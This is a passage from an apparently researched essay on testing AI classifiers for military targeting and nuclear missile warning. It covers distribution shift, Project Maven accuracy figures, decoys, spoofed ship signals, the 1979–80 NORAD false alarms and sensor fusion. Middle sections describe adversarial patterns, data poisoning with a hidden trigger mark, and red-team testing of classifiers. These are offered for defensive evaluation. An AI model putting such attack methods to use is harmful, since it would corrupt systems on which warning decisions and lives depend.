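The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the strangeness of its correct label is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of ranking in the first 90, in which case the correct label is in the set. This is true even if the classifier is bad, though its sets will be large.

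The sets are guaranteed to contain the correct label 90 percent of the time only if new images come from the same source as the calibration images. If snow pushes the correct label's score below the 0.2 cutoff in 40 percent of images, the sets will contain that label only 60 percent of the time. The screen will still show "90 percent," and the sets may be small enough to look reassuring.

A change in the mix of objects can break the guarantee too. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee held on familiar medical images but failed when the images changed, and also when only the proportions of the diagnoses changed. This happens because the 90 percent is an average. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that a method can reach it by covering every familiar case and failing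 on all the unfamiliar ones. If 90 percent of the vehicles in a test are familiar types and the rest are a new launcher, a method that covers every familiar type and always misses the launcher passes. If half the vehicles on the road in a crisis were that launcher, the same method would be right half the time.

In *Multi-source conformal prediction*, Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury (2026) try to reduce the problem by keeping separate calibration images for each region and using those from the region that most resembles the new image. They tested the method on satellite images from five regions, with 62 possible labels. With a target of 90 percent, the prediction sets contained the right label 88.6 percent of the time. The median set had about seven labels, and Asia and Europe were harder than the other regions. All five regions supplied both calibration and test images, so the experiment does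 not show how well the method would work in a region that had not been sampled.

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) addresses the harder case, in which engineers have images from the new setting but no correct labels for them. Its method recovered some of the lost coverage on standard collections of handwritten digits and small photographs, but the prediction sets grew larger. That is probably the right trade for a warning officer, because a set containing both "missile launcher" and "fuel truck" is a good reason to take another look, even though it is a poor basis for a strike.

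### Retraining, and the Maven figures

Testers have to repeat all of these tests after every update. Retraining on snow can change a classifier's output on sand, and a threshold of 0.9 may let through a different number of false alarms once the scores have changed. Testers also have to recompute the strangeness values for the 99 calibration images. It also helps never to show the engineers the results for one region, because a team that checks its work against the same held-back images for a year will gradually fit the classifier to them.

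Project Maven shows why armed forces cannot simply freeze a classifier that has passed its tests. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a book on the project, told The Wire China in a 2026 interview that the early training videos came largely from drones over the Middle East. In the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. In Ukraine, the classifiers failed to recognize objects in snow. They also could not pick out tanks that had lost their turrets, so the classifiers were useless for judging battle damage.

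The project collected new satellite images of Russian tanks, and its contractors retrained the classifiers. Detection scores that had dropped to between 10 and 30 percent began to recover. As Manson notes, this took time, and delay is most dangerous to an armed force in the opening days of a war.

Ships have also been difficult. In 2023 the project began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale, and it has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a classifier that can recognize a Chinese destroyer. Manson reports that accuracy is still well below what users want. On a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

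The most quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting. The Kyiv Independent summarized them that year, writing that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's accuracy was about 60 percent, and 30 percent in snow. The figures were useful partly because, according to Manson, the project had long had no human baseline for its classifiers.

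In 2026, coverage of the Iran war and the strike on the school in Minab repeated the same numbers. Air Force Times used them in the present tense, though it credited Bloomberg's 2024 report. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* presented 60 percent as an assessment of Maven's targeting during the Iran campaign and concluded that about two in five targets contained serious errors. That is wrong, because the figures are about two years older than the war. Tech Brew, also writing about Iran, correctly dated them to military testing as of 2024. They don't show how Maven performed in Iran, where the classifiers may have been better or worse.

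Accounts also differ on what caused the drop below 30 percent. Snow is a much more likely cause than desert terrain, which Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) blames, citing places such as western Iraq where weather can suddenly change the landscape. The 2024 summary names snow, which also fits Manson's later account of Ukraine. A sandstorm could confuse the classifier, but its training data emphasized deserts and its success rate fell in other surroundings, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a digest of Bloomberg's reporting.

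Even when correctly dated, the figures give only the share of tanks or other objects that the classifiers identified, not how many trucks and trees were mislabeled as tanks. They also cover only the computer-vision models, which are one of the sources that the Maven Smart System puts on its map.

### Almost no attacks to learn from

Developers of an attack-warning classifier cannot collect more examples of real attacks the way a project can photograph more tanks, so they rely on simulations, exercises and test launches for both training and testing.

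Having few test launches limits what a test can prove. If a system detects all 30 test launches, its true miss rate could still be almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show with the same confidence that it detects at least 99 percent of launches, testers need 299 launches without a miss. The result applies only to launches like the ones in the test.

Conformal prediction has the same limit. An overall guarantee is worthless here, since a method that leaves "launch" out of every set of possible labels could still include the correct label for 9,990 of the 10,000 hot spots. The guarantee has to cover launches separately, which requires calibration images of real launches. At least 9 are needed for a 90 percent guarantee, 99 for 99 percent and 999 for 99.9 percent. With fewer, the method can meet the guarantee only by putting "launch" in every set.

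Simulation can supply any number of examples, and the military already uses artificial images for targets it can rarely photograph, such as Chinese and Russian missiles. But if the training and test images come from the same simulator, the test can miss the simulator's errors. If the simulator draws every missile plume slightly too bright, for example, the classifier learns to look for bright plumes, passes the test and misses the dimmer real ones. A second team should build the test simulator from separate assumptions, and testers should check both simulators against whatever real launches they have. Testers can measure false alarms directly because harmless sunlight, fires and volcanoes are plentiful, so a warning classifier's measured false-alarm rate is usually more trustworthy than its miss rate.

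Exercises make testing more realistic, especially for conventional targets. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in live-fire training with real sensors and time pressure. But people on the same side both placed the targets and looked for them, so the training did not test Maven against a real adversary.

### Camouflage, decoys and false signals

Deception differs from unfamiliar conditions such as snow because an opponent can study the classifier and look for its weak points. The opponent may want to hide something real, make the classifier report something that is not there, or do one to make the other easier.

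Camouflage still works against automatic targeting. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. This is a practitioner's estimate for drones at the front, not the result of a controlled test. He considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives, where the targets are in the open. A detection rate measured on vehicles in plain view may therefore be far too high for a crisis in which the other side has begun to hide its launchers. Training on camouflaged vehicles helps with the kinds of netting and paint in the training set, and radar can penetrate some coverings, but neither helps detect a vehicle in a tunnel.

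A classifier that works from photographs relies only on appearance, so it can label a well-made decoy "tank" without malfunctioning. Airwars lists decoys, along with snow and dense foliage, among the factors known to hinder Maven. A heat sensor can expose a cheap decoy that lacks a warm engine, but the opponent can put a heater inside. A second sensor therefore helps only if the decoy does not fool both. In a crisis, a dummy missile launcher can protect real ones by drawing fire, but it can also make routine activity look like preparation for an attack.

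Adversarial patterns are designed to fool the classifier rather than the human eye. Engineers use a program to search for small changes to an image that alter its label, or for a printed pattern that does the same when stuck to an object. In published experiments, such patterns have made image classifiers fail to detect people and misclassify road signs. They tend to work best against the classifier they were built for and to weaken as distance, angle and light change, which they do a great deal for a satellite. The most common defense is to include attacked images in the training data. This helps against similar attacks but often reduces accuracy somewhat on normal images. Researchers have broken many other published defenses by designing new attacks specifically against them.

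An enemy can sabotage a classifier before it enters service by corrupting its training data, which is called data poisoning. In laboratory experiments, researchers have changed a small share of the training images so that the finished classifier works normally except on images that contain a chosen mark, to which it gives the label they planted. Ordinary accuracy tests will not find this, because the test images do not contain the mark. Recording each image's source and having separate people check the labels makes poisoning harder, but armed forces have had trouble with labels even without enemy interference. Manson recounts that service members labeled images for Maven inconsistently, and that some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures.

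The concern now includes AI agents that break into databases and change the data. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports August 2026 remarks by Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command. He said he expects such attacks and that the government was putting considerable effort into protecting its data against them. He gave no example of a military classifier poisoned in this way.

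### False ships in the Taiwan Strait

The clearest recent cases of deception that could provoke an alarm come from the sea, and the deception involves no machine learning. Crews enter much of their ship's identity data into the Automatic Identification System themselves, so they can falsify it. Starting in late August 2025, a signal identifying its source as "Russian Warship 532" repeatedly appeared and disappeared in the Taiwan Strait, the East China Sea and the Yellow Sea, covering long distances faster than any ship can sail. O'Neil and Shats (2026), in *Silent Shadows*, a study for the Institute for the Study of War, found that on September 17 the signal moved in step with a Chinese fishing boat, which was probably transmitting it. No government or major news outlet had reported a Russian warship there.

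In December 2024 a Philippine coast guard spokesman accused China of faking the signal of a coast guard ship very close to the Philippine shore, probably from a dredger. O'Neil and Shats think such signals may be meant to test how Taiwan and the Philippines respond, overwhelm their patrols with apparent intruders and hide China's real activity. The signals alone cannot confirm these inferences. A false identity can also implicate a country that has nothing to do with the event, and an officer who believed the signal would have worried about Russia.

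Repeated false contacts can eventually hide a real one. In March 2021, Taiwan stopped sending jets to meet every Chinese flight into its air defense identification zone. Those flights were real, but O'Neil and Shats suggest that a constant flow of unidentifiable ships could wear down Taiwan's coast guard in the same way. Officers who raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms also become more likely to miss a real contact, which may be the opponent's aim.

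Simple checks catch crude fakes. Software can reject a track that shows a ship moving at an impossible speed, or compare a ship's reported position with a radar or satellite image. It can also look for odd behavior. CSIS's *Signals in the Swarm* used mostly fixed rules to narrow 11,895 ship identifiers near Taiwan in 2024 to 315 Chinese fishing vessels and flag 128 of those as suspicious. One rule flagged boats that spent more than 30 percent of their time in places such as Chinese military drill zones and less than 10 percent in good fishing areas. One suspect, which may have been a single boat or several sharing an identity, changed its name more than 1,300 times in a year and switched off its signal an estimated 998 times.

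CSIS acknowledges that it cannot observe what the crews intended. It had no confirmed list of boats working for the Chinese state to check the 128 against, so its method's false-alarm rate is unknown. False signals can also introduce errors into the data used to train machine-learning models. Developers can use ships' broadcasts to label radar and satellite images automatically, so a fishing boat that broadcasts "warship" may be labeled as one.

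### An opponent who adapts

A fixed test cannot show how well a set of rules will work against an opponent who adapts to them. The CSIS rules may have separated fishing from other activity quite well in 2024, but they are now public. A captain can stay off the list by spending 29 percent of the time in the drill zones and stopping over a fishing ground on the way home, and the test on the 2024 data would still give the same result.

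Secrecy delays an opponent from finding a decoy that works but does not prevent it, since the opponent can learn by trial. If a classifier rejects 95 percent of decoy designs, an opponent who tries 20 independent designs has a 64 percent chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.95^20). If the opponent can see which one drew a response, perhaps because a patrol boat came out to look, it will build only that design from then on. The classifier's failure rate against decoys then rises from 5 percent to nearly 100 percent, although the classifier has not changed. Visible reactions to false contacts therefore reveal information about the threshold.

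A better test uses a red team that tries to fool the classifier. The team should know roughly as much about the classifier as a foreign intelligence service could, and it should get many attempts and see the result of each. Testers then report how many attempts the team needed, which is more useful than a percentage. The team should separately try to move a real launcher without triggering a warning and to trigger a warning when no launcher is there, because a defense against one can make the other easier. For example, a classifier that treats every covered truck as a possible launcher will miss very few real launchers but give many false warnings. After the engineers fix the weaknesses the team found, the team should try again with new methods.

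## Confirming a warning with a second sensor

A decoy that fools one sensor may fail against another that measures something else. Missile-warning officers use the same principle to guard against accidental errors. Under the rule of dual phenomenology, two sensors that work on different physical principles must both indicate an attack before anyone treats it as real. Hart and Goldwater, the senators who investigated the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, called the rule a critical part of the warning system's design.

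In the American system, infrared satellites are the first to detect a missile, by the heat of its motor, but they lose it when the motor burns out after a few minutes. Ground radar can still track the missile then, but only once it has risen above the radar's horizon. Hart and Goldwater expected satellites to report shortly after launch, coastal radars to detect a submarine's missiles within minutes, and northern radars to detect intercontinental missiles, which fly for about 30 minutes, several minutes later.

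Waiting for the second sensor can use up much of the time for a decision. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, once took a call at about four in the morning about a submarine missile that a warning system had falsely detected off Oregon. He wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes," according to *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, from the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

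Infrared and radar sensors produce false alarms for different reasons. Sunlight on clouds set off the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983, and radar would probably not have repeated it. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, as the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts. An infrared satellite watching the Soviet Union would have detected no rocket plumes.

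Two sensors of the same kind give less protection. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Peter Hayes (2026) examined a 2011 American rulebook for missile warning, which may since have changed. Under its rules for regional warning, an area got the top rating only if two infrared satellites could watch all of it from different angles. The second angle helps locate a missile and can reveal that a signal is only a reflection, but a large fire looks hot from both angles. Infrared or radar coverage was also rated "green" if that type of sensor covered at least 75 percent of the threat area. Even if both were rated green, a launch from a part that one type did not cover might have no second sensor to confirm it.

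### The training attack of November 1979

None of the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 involved machine learning. On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles.

Those command posts also received some data directly from the sensors. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw signs that the attack was not real. The infrared satellites and the radars were working normally, and neither had detected any launches. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave President Carter this account in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and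 Brown, 1979).

Brown emphasized that no nuclear-armed aircraft had gone on alert. But NORAD had launched 10 fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president, according to the National Security Archive.

The attack was a simulation for testing NORAD's computers that had reached the live display. Early press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander wrote that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, it got a separate $16 million test center, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by congressional auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO).

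### The faulty chip of June 1980

The next serious alarm began at SAC in the early hours of June 3, 1980. The times below come mainly from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, and the count soon jumps to 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
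| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles |
| Soon after | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 intercontinental missiles that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC phoned NORAD soon after the first display and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch. The command posts' boards also showed direct readings from satellites and radars, which stayed blank throughout. Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had decided within minutes that the data were false. Officers also noticed that the numbers followed no plausible plan of attack and differed from one command post to another.

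The alert still lasted about half an hour. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, because the conference itself had triggered its departure.

The fault was in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other command posts. NORAD constantly tested the lines by sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route, so it never showed the false missiles.

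NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile displays reappeared on June 6. A software fix meant to catch them failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Officers called a conference two minutes after the first false display and closed it about two minutes later, according to the times in Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*. SAC's alert lasted 17 minutes.

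Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack, even from a single source. Under the new rule Budura describes, SAC would wait until NORAD had at least medium confidence in the warning or the sensors' direct data showed an attack. NORAD also changed the line-check messages so they no longer looked like attack reports, and installed a screen showing what it was sending. The command posts kept a telephone line open so people could overrule a false display, according to a fact sheet forwarded by Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser.

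Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war. In 1985 GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." These judgments are compatible, because forces can start bomber engines prematurely without being close to launching missiles. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan raised the more troubling possibility that the Soviet Union might have been testing missiles at the same time. The satellites would then have detected real plumes, which could have seemed to confirm the false alarms.

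### How much a second sensor adds

In the invented crisis week, an alarm from the first sensor had about a 5 percent chance of being true. Out of 1,000 such alarms, 50 would be true and 950 false. Suppose a second sensor detects 95 percent of attacks and repeats 1 percent of the first sensor's false alarms. It would confirm 47.5 of the true alarms on average (50 × 0.95) and 9.5 of the false ones (950 × 0.01):

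47.5 / (47.5 + 9.5) ≈ 0.83

The probability of an attack rises from 5 percent to about 83 percent. Now suppose the two sensors have correlated errors, meaning errors that tend to occur together, so that the second repeats 20 percent of the false alarms. It then confirms 190 of them:

47.5 / (47.5 + 190) = 0.20

| | Repeats 1% of false alarms | Repeats 20% of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack if the second sensor confirms | 83% | 20% |
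| Chance of attack if it reports nothing | 0.3% | 0.3% |

An official who thinks a false alarm and a miss are equally bad should act on a warning that is 83 percent likely to be true, but not on one that is 20 percent likely to be true. The second sensor's detection rate is the same in both cases, so a buyer who sees only that rate cannot tell which case applies.

Correlated false alarms barely change the bottom row. If a working sensor that detects 95 percent of attacks shows nothing, an attack is unlikely. Officers in 1979 and 1980 relied on this kind of evidence when satellites and radars that were working normally detected no missiles. Their success shows that a second sensor can expose a false warning, but it is much weaker evidence for trusting two sensors that agree.

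Requiring both sensors to report an attack also increases misses. If the sensors miss attacks independently, the pair detects 94 percent of attacks (0.99 × 0.95), compared with 99 percent for the first sensor alone. Agreement between the sensors also does not make up for a very low base rate. In the invented system's ordinary year, when 1 alarm in 10,000 is true, confirmation by the better second sensor raises the chance of an attack to only about 1 percent.

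### Why two sensors make the same mistake

Sensors that measure different things can still share computers and procedures. On March 5, 1980, a computer at a new radar site mistook a simulated target for a real one and reported it to NORAD. The next day, someone set a switch incorrectly during a satellite test, and a ground station in Australia sent test data as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) shows that officers caught both errors quickly, partly because they knew about the tests. If one exercise had fed the same simulated attack into both systems, the satellite's infrared warning and the radar warning would have matched.

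Shared software can also make one detection look like two. Hayes describes a ground station in Colorado that processed satellite data for both nuclear and regional warning. Regional commanders accepted more false reports to get faster warnings, because short-range missiles arrive quickly. An officer who received a report from each system might be seeing the same hot spot twice.

Two sensors can also produce the same false warning because their classifiers were trained on the same data. Suppose a contractor trains an infrared classifier and a radar classifier on the same simulated launches, and the simulator makes every large space rocket climb like a weapon. Both classifiers could then mistake a real space launch for an attack. The same could happen if separate teams trained the classifiers on the same mislabeled archive. If a single fusion model combines the sensor data and makes the final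 decision, its errors can affect every warning, however different the sensors are.

An opponent can also create a shared error by firing a real rocket to provoke a reaction. The infrared and radar readings would both be correct, but treating the launch as an attack would be a mistake. The Soviet training launch of March 1980 had a similar effect by accident. GAO explains that the direction and path of one of the missiles suggested it could hit the United States.

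People can also make one sensor's report depend on the other's. A radar officer who hears that a satellite has detected a launch may accept a faint track that they would otherwise dismiss as clutter. The commander then receives two reports, but the second is partly a result of the first. Radar officers should record their own judgment before they learn what the satellite detected.

### Separate verdicts or one fused score

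In late fusion, each sensor's data goes to its own classifier, and a person or a rule compares the results. Dual phenomenology works this way. In early fusion, one model takes the measurements from all the sensors and produces a single score.

Early fusion can use evidence that late fusion discards. If a missile produces a faint plume and a faint radar track, each signal may fall just below its own alarm threshold, so neither classifier reports the missile. An early-fusion model can combine the two weak signals.

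A second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the invented system had two sensors, each as good as the original, and engineers set every arrangement to detect 99 percent of attacks. If the scores again form bell curves, the false-alarm rates would be as follows.

| Arrangement | Errors independent | Half the random variation shared |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10 a year | 10 a year |
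| Two separate verdicts that must agree | 1 in 20 years | About 1.5 a year |
| Early fusion | 1 in 2,000 years | About 1 in 2 years |

No real system's scores follow a bell curve closely enough to support a figure like 2,000 years. But the table shows why engineers like early fusion, which has fewer false alarms in both columns. It also shows how much worse either method performs when the sensors share errors.

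A well-designed fused system can also keep working when one sensor fails, and it can produce an answer sooner than two teams comparing results. Austin Long, a nuclear scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues for fusion in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). He notes that computers already do much of the processing of American infrared and radar data. AI could combine those data with records of past launches and intelligence on an opponent's readiness. Long thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with that of the existing system, but he gives no error rates for either.

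Adding intelligence can also lead officials to count the same evidence twice. In the running example, the 5 percent figure already reflects what they know about the crisis. Double counting occurs if a fused score also includes the opponent's readiness and officials then adjust it upward because tension is high.

The main drawback of early fusion is that nobody can trace the output back to individual sensors. A score of 0.97 might mean that infrared and radar both detected a missile, or that a very strong infrared signal outweighed a radar that detected nothing. In June 1980, officers could compare the computer's missile count with the direct sensor readings on the same board, which would have been impossible if the board had shown only a fused score.

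Engineers can partly recover the lost information by running the fused model again without one sensor's data. If the score stays high without the radar data, the radar may have contributed little, but a model trained on both sensors may behave oddly when one is missing. Keeping a separate classifier for each sensor alongside the fused model is better. The fused score can alert people to faint events, while the separate results show whether the sensors agree. Those results are useful only if the classifiers are trained on different data and the fused score is not counted as one of the two confirmations.

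### China's warning posture

China has the infrared warning satellites and large ground radars needed for dual phenomenology, and the Pentagon assesses that it wants to be able to launch on warning. It is not publicly known whether China requires both kinds of sensor to agree. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a 2026 analysis for the journal China Brief, Richter and Tom looked for evidence of this safeguard in Chinese military and technical writing and concluded that China probably lacks it.

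Richter and Tom found much more interest in speed and in fusing data. Researchers linked to a Chinese missile test site proposed combining several sensors to identify ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. Other military researchers designed models that merge different sensors' measurements of a missile's characteristics into one result. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about missed attacks, whereas American military analysts worried more about false alarms.

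Several Chinese researchers at the air force's Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. In 2021 a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper cited American and Soviet false alarms as a reason not to automate retaliation. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have an automated system. But they rarely found proposals for a rule or procedure that would slow the response until a second sensor had confirmed the attack.

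Richter and Tom caution that outsiders cannot judge this with high confidence, because China keeps its warning system and its conditions for nuclear use secret. They note that research on sensor fusion does not rule out a two-sensor requirement. They would change their assessment given evidence that fused results were only advisory, that separate algorithms assessed the data from each type of sensor, or that leaders were discussing false alarms more.

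Their evidence shows more about what Chinese engineers are working on than about what a Chinese commander must do before a launch. Engineers usually write about engineering solutions, and a launch procedure would probably be secret in any country. The lack of a published two-sensor rule is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. The engineers' interest in fusion is still concerning, because a commander who receives only a fused result could not apply such a rule.

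Cruise missiles and bombers are hard for any country to confirm with a second sensor. They give off much less heat than a ballistic missile's rocket motor, and they can change course, so a short track does not reveal the target. Satellite photographs might help, but one Chinese analyst admitted that people cannot examine images fast enough to track stealth aircraft. Many of these weapons can also carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and neither sensor can distinguish between the two. Richter and Tom infer that China wants to detect these weapons mainly to shoot them down, not as a basis for nuclear retaliation.

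### Testing whether sensors are independent

Testers cannot tell from separate error rates whether two sensors make mistakes on the same events. They need a joint record of both sensors' outputs for each event. Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 NORAD had not even kept a record of false messages from its own computers and communications equipment, although its spokesmen thought these might occur two or three times a year.

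The record of each event should include each sensor's score before fusion, the software versions, the weather and what each operator already knew. Suppose the invented system processes 50,000 harmless events in five years. The first sensor raises false alarms on 50 of them, and the second on 500, or 1 percent. If their errors are independent, the expected number of shared false alarms is about 0.5 (50 × 0.01). If the record contains 10, the second sensor was wrong on 20 percent of the events that the first got wrong, and a confirmed alarm during a crisis week has only a 20 percent chance of being true.

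Ruling out a repeat rate of 20 percent or more at the usual 95 percent confidence level would take 14 false alarms in a row without a repeat, which the first sensor produces in about 17 months. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take 299 in a row, or about 30 years. Testers can shorten this to about three years by logging events at the lower threshold, which produces 100 false alarms a year, without sending the extra alarms to anyone. The result is less certain, because the added weak signals may have different causes from the strong ones.

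An average can also hide a shared fault that appears only in heavy snow or after a software update, so testers should compare repeat rates under different conditions. To measure how much one operator influences another, they can replay known false alarms to radar officers and tell half of them that a satellite has detected a launch. If that half confirms more of the false alarms than the other half, the two verdicts are not independent.

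Peacetime records will contain few, if any, deliberate attempts to fool both sensors, so in a crisis the second sensor could repeat the first one's false alarms far more often than it did in those records. A red team should therefore try to make both sensors report the same false attack, both by imitating a launch and by tampering with the software and data the sensors share.

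## Inferring intent from what the sensors show

People responding to an alarm can confuse three questions: what an object is, what it is doing and what its owner intends. Classifiers can help with the first two, because objects and movements produce heat, reflections or radio signals that a sensor can measure. Sensors cannot measure intent, so people have to infer it from the object's behavior and from what they already believe about its owner. For example, two independent sensors can establish that a rocket has left the ground without showing why someone launched it.

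Some countries carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which normally stay in a garrison but can drive out and hide. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study of surveillance in nuclear crises by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, lists departures from garrison among the warning signs that drones could watch for. Suppose a classifier correctly reports that 12 of these trucks have left their garrison. The crews may be on an exercise, or their government may be hiding the missiles from an attack it fears, or it may be preparing to fire them.

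The next table uses invented figures for one week of a crisis. The first column of numbers gives an analyst's beliefs before the launchers moved, and the last gives those beliefs after the move, updated by Bayes' rule.

| Explanation | Chance before | Chance that launchers would leave | Chance after they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing to attack | 1% | 95% | 4% |
| Taking precautions | 20% | 80% | 59% |
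| Holding an exercise | 10% | 100% | 37% |
| None of these | 69% | 0% | 0% |

The classifier in this example makes no mistakes, so improving it would not change the 4 percent chance of an attack. To change that estimate, the analyst needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than under the others, such as an announcement months earlier of an exercise. Precautions and attack preparations are much harder to tell apart, because a government wants its missiles ready to fire and protected from enemy strikes whether it fears an attack or plans one.

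Better surveillance can cause the movement it detects. Hersman and colleagues give the example of North Korea. If it thought the United States could track and destroy its mobile missiles, it might assume that any American surveillance aircraft in its airspace threatened them. It would then have a reason to disperse the missiles early, or to use them before losing them. Hersman and colleagues add that monitoring can also calm a crisis by confirming that a state is not preparing to attack.

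### Signals, expectations and decisions

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) why the United States failed to foresee the Japanese attack of December 1941 even though it was reading Japan's diplomatic code. She called the clues that pointed to the attack "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or conflicting information around them "noise." The two are easy to tell apart only after the event. On the morning of the attack, an Army radar in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft more than 100 miles away. The officer who took the report thought they were American bombers due from California and told the operators not to worry.

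A classifier can remove some noise by searching images that nobody has time to open. But much of the noise before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 was accurate information about something else, such as Japan's preparations for the attacks it also made in Southeast Asia. A classifier that correctly identifies more ships and aircraft adds to this kind of noise, and someone still has to work out which facts are related.

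In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people fit new information into theories they already hold and demand more proof of what they do not expect. He thought this was often reasonable, since nobody could make sense of ambiguous evidence without some expectations. The danger is that officials with opposite theories can read the same report and both become more confident.

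A classifier gives the same image the same score in a calm week and a tense one, which is an advantage over a frightened officer. But human expectations still affect its scores through the choice of labels, indicators and training examples. Someone labeling old images of launchers leaving their garrison knows that no war followed, and will probably mark nearly all of them "exercise." A classifier trained on those images may classify the first day of a real attack as an exercise too. If its developers provide only the labels "normal" and "attack preparation," it has to classify every precaution as one or the other.

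Jervis also developed the idea of the security dilemma, which John Herz and Herbert Butterfield had described around 1950. In this dilemma, what one state does to make itself safer can make others less safe, and they respond. In a 1978 article, Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive and defensive preparations look alike. A classifier can help distinguish these preparations if they differ visibly, as a minefield and a landing ship do, but not if the same launcher serves both purposes.

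Richard Betts, another political scientist, put more of the blame on leaders, arguing in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the most serious intelligence failures seldom come from the people who collect information and most often from the leaders who use it. Warnings are usually ambiguous, and acting on them is costly and may provoke the other side, so leaders wait. Betts considered some failures inevitable, partly because fixing one can cause another. For example, a more sensitive warning system produces more false alarms, so people learn to ignore it. Classifiers mainly improve collection and early analysis. They may give leaders more time to decide, but leaders could still use that time to wait for certainty.

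### Israel's mistake in 1973

Israel had plenty of data before Egypt and Syria attacked it on October 6, 1973. On October 4, a reconnaissance flight photographed an exceptionally large Egyptian force along the Suez Canal. The families of Soviet advisers were also leaving Egypt and Syria. On October 5, Israeli military intelligence still judged war unlikely.

Its analysts assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption "the Concept." It came from good sources and was correct for a time. In late 1972, however, President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without waiting for the weapons. The analysts kept relying on the Concept and explained the Egyptian buildup as an exercise, which was Egypt's cover story, and the Syrian buildup as a precaution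 against an Israeli attack.

An alarm in the spring had strengthened their confidence. Israel had prepared for war after receiving warnings, but no attack came, and the head of military intelligence, who had doubted the warnings, seemed to have been right. In early October, a junior officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the Egyptian exercise might be hiding preparations for war, but his superior did not pass the report up.

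A modern classifier could have counted the guns and bridging equipment faster, and a comparison with earlier exercises might have made the size of the buildup harder to dismiss. But the classifier could not have detected Sadat's change of policy in the photographs. Analysts can guard against this kind of mistake by writing down in advance what evidence would make them give up their main assumption. In 1973 they could have asked what Egypt would do first if it had decided to attack without the bombers, and looked for that.

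### RYaN and the signs of a first strike

While Israel's analysts explained away real preparations for war, Soviet intelligence spent the 1980s looking for preparations that did not exist. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy," according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018). In that order, he expressed no matching concern about false alarms. The program that followed was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack."

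A February 1983 directive gave KGB stations abroad 20 tasks, including finding out how much blood was in blood banks and what church leaders were doing. The National Security Archive considers many of these very poor indicators, although watching missile depots might have revealed a real attack. The full catalogue eventually had 292 indicators. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* dates it to 1984 or 1985 and lists the White House parking lot among the indicators. *The War Scare That Wasn't*, by the historian Miles, also lists officials abruptly leaving dinners, museums moving their artifacts and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers.

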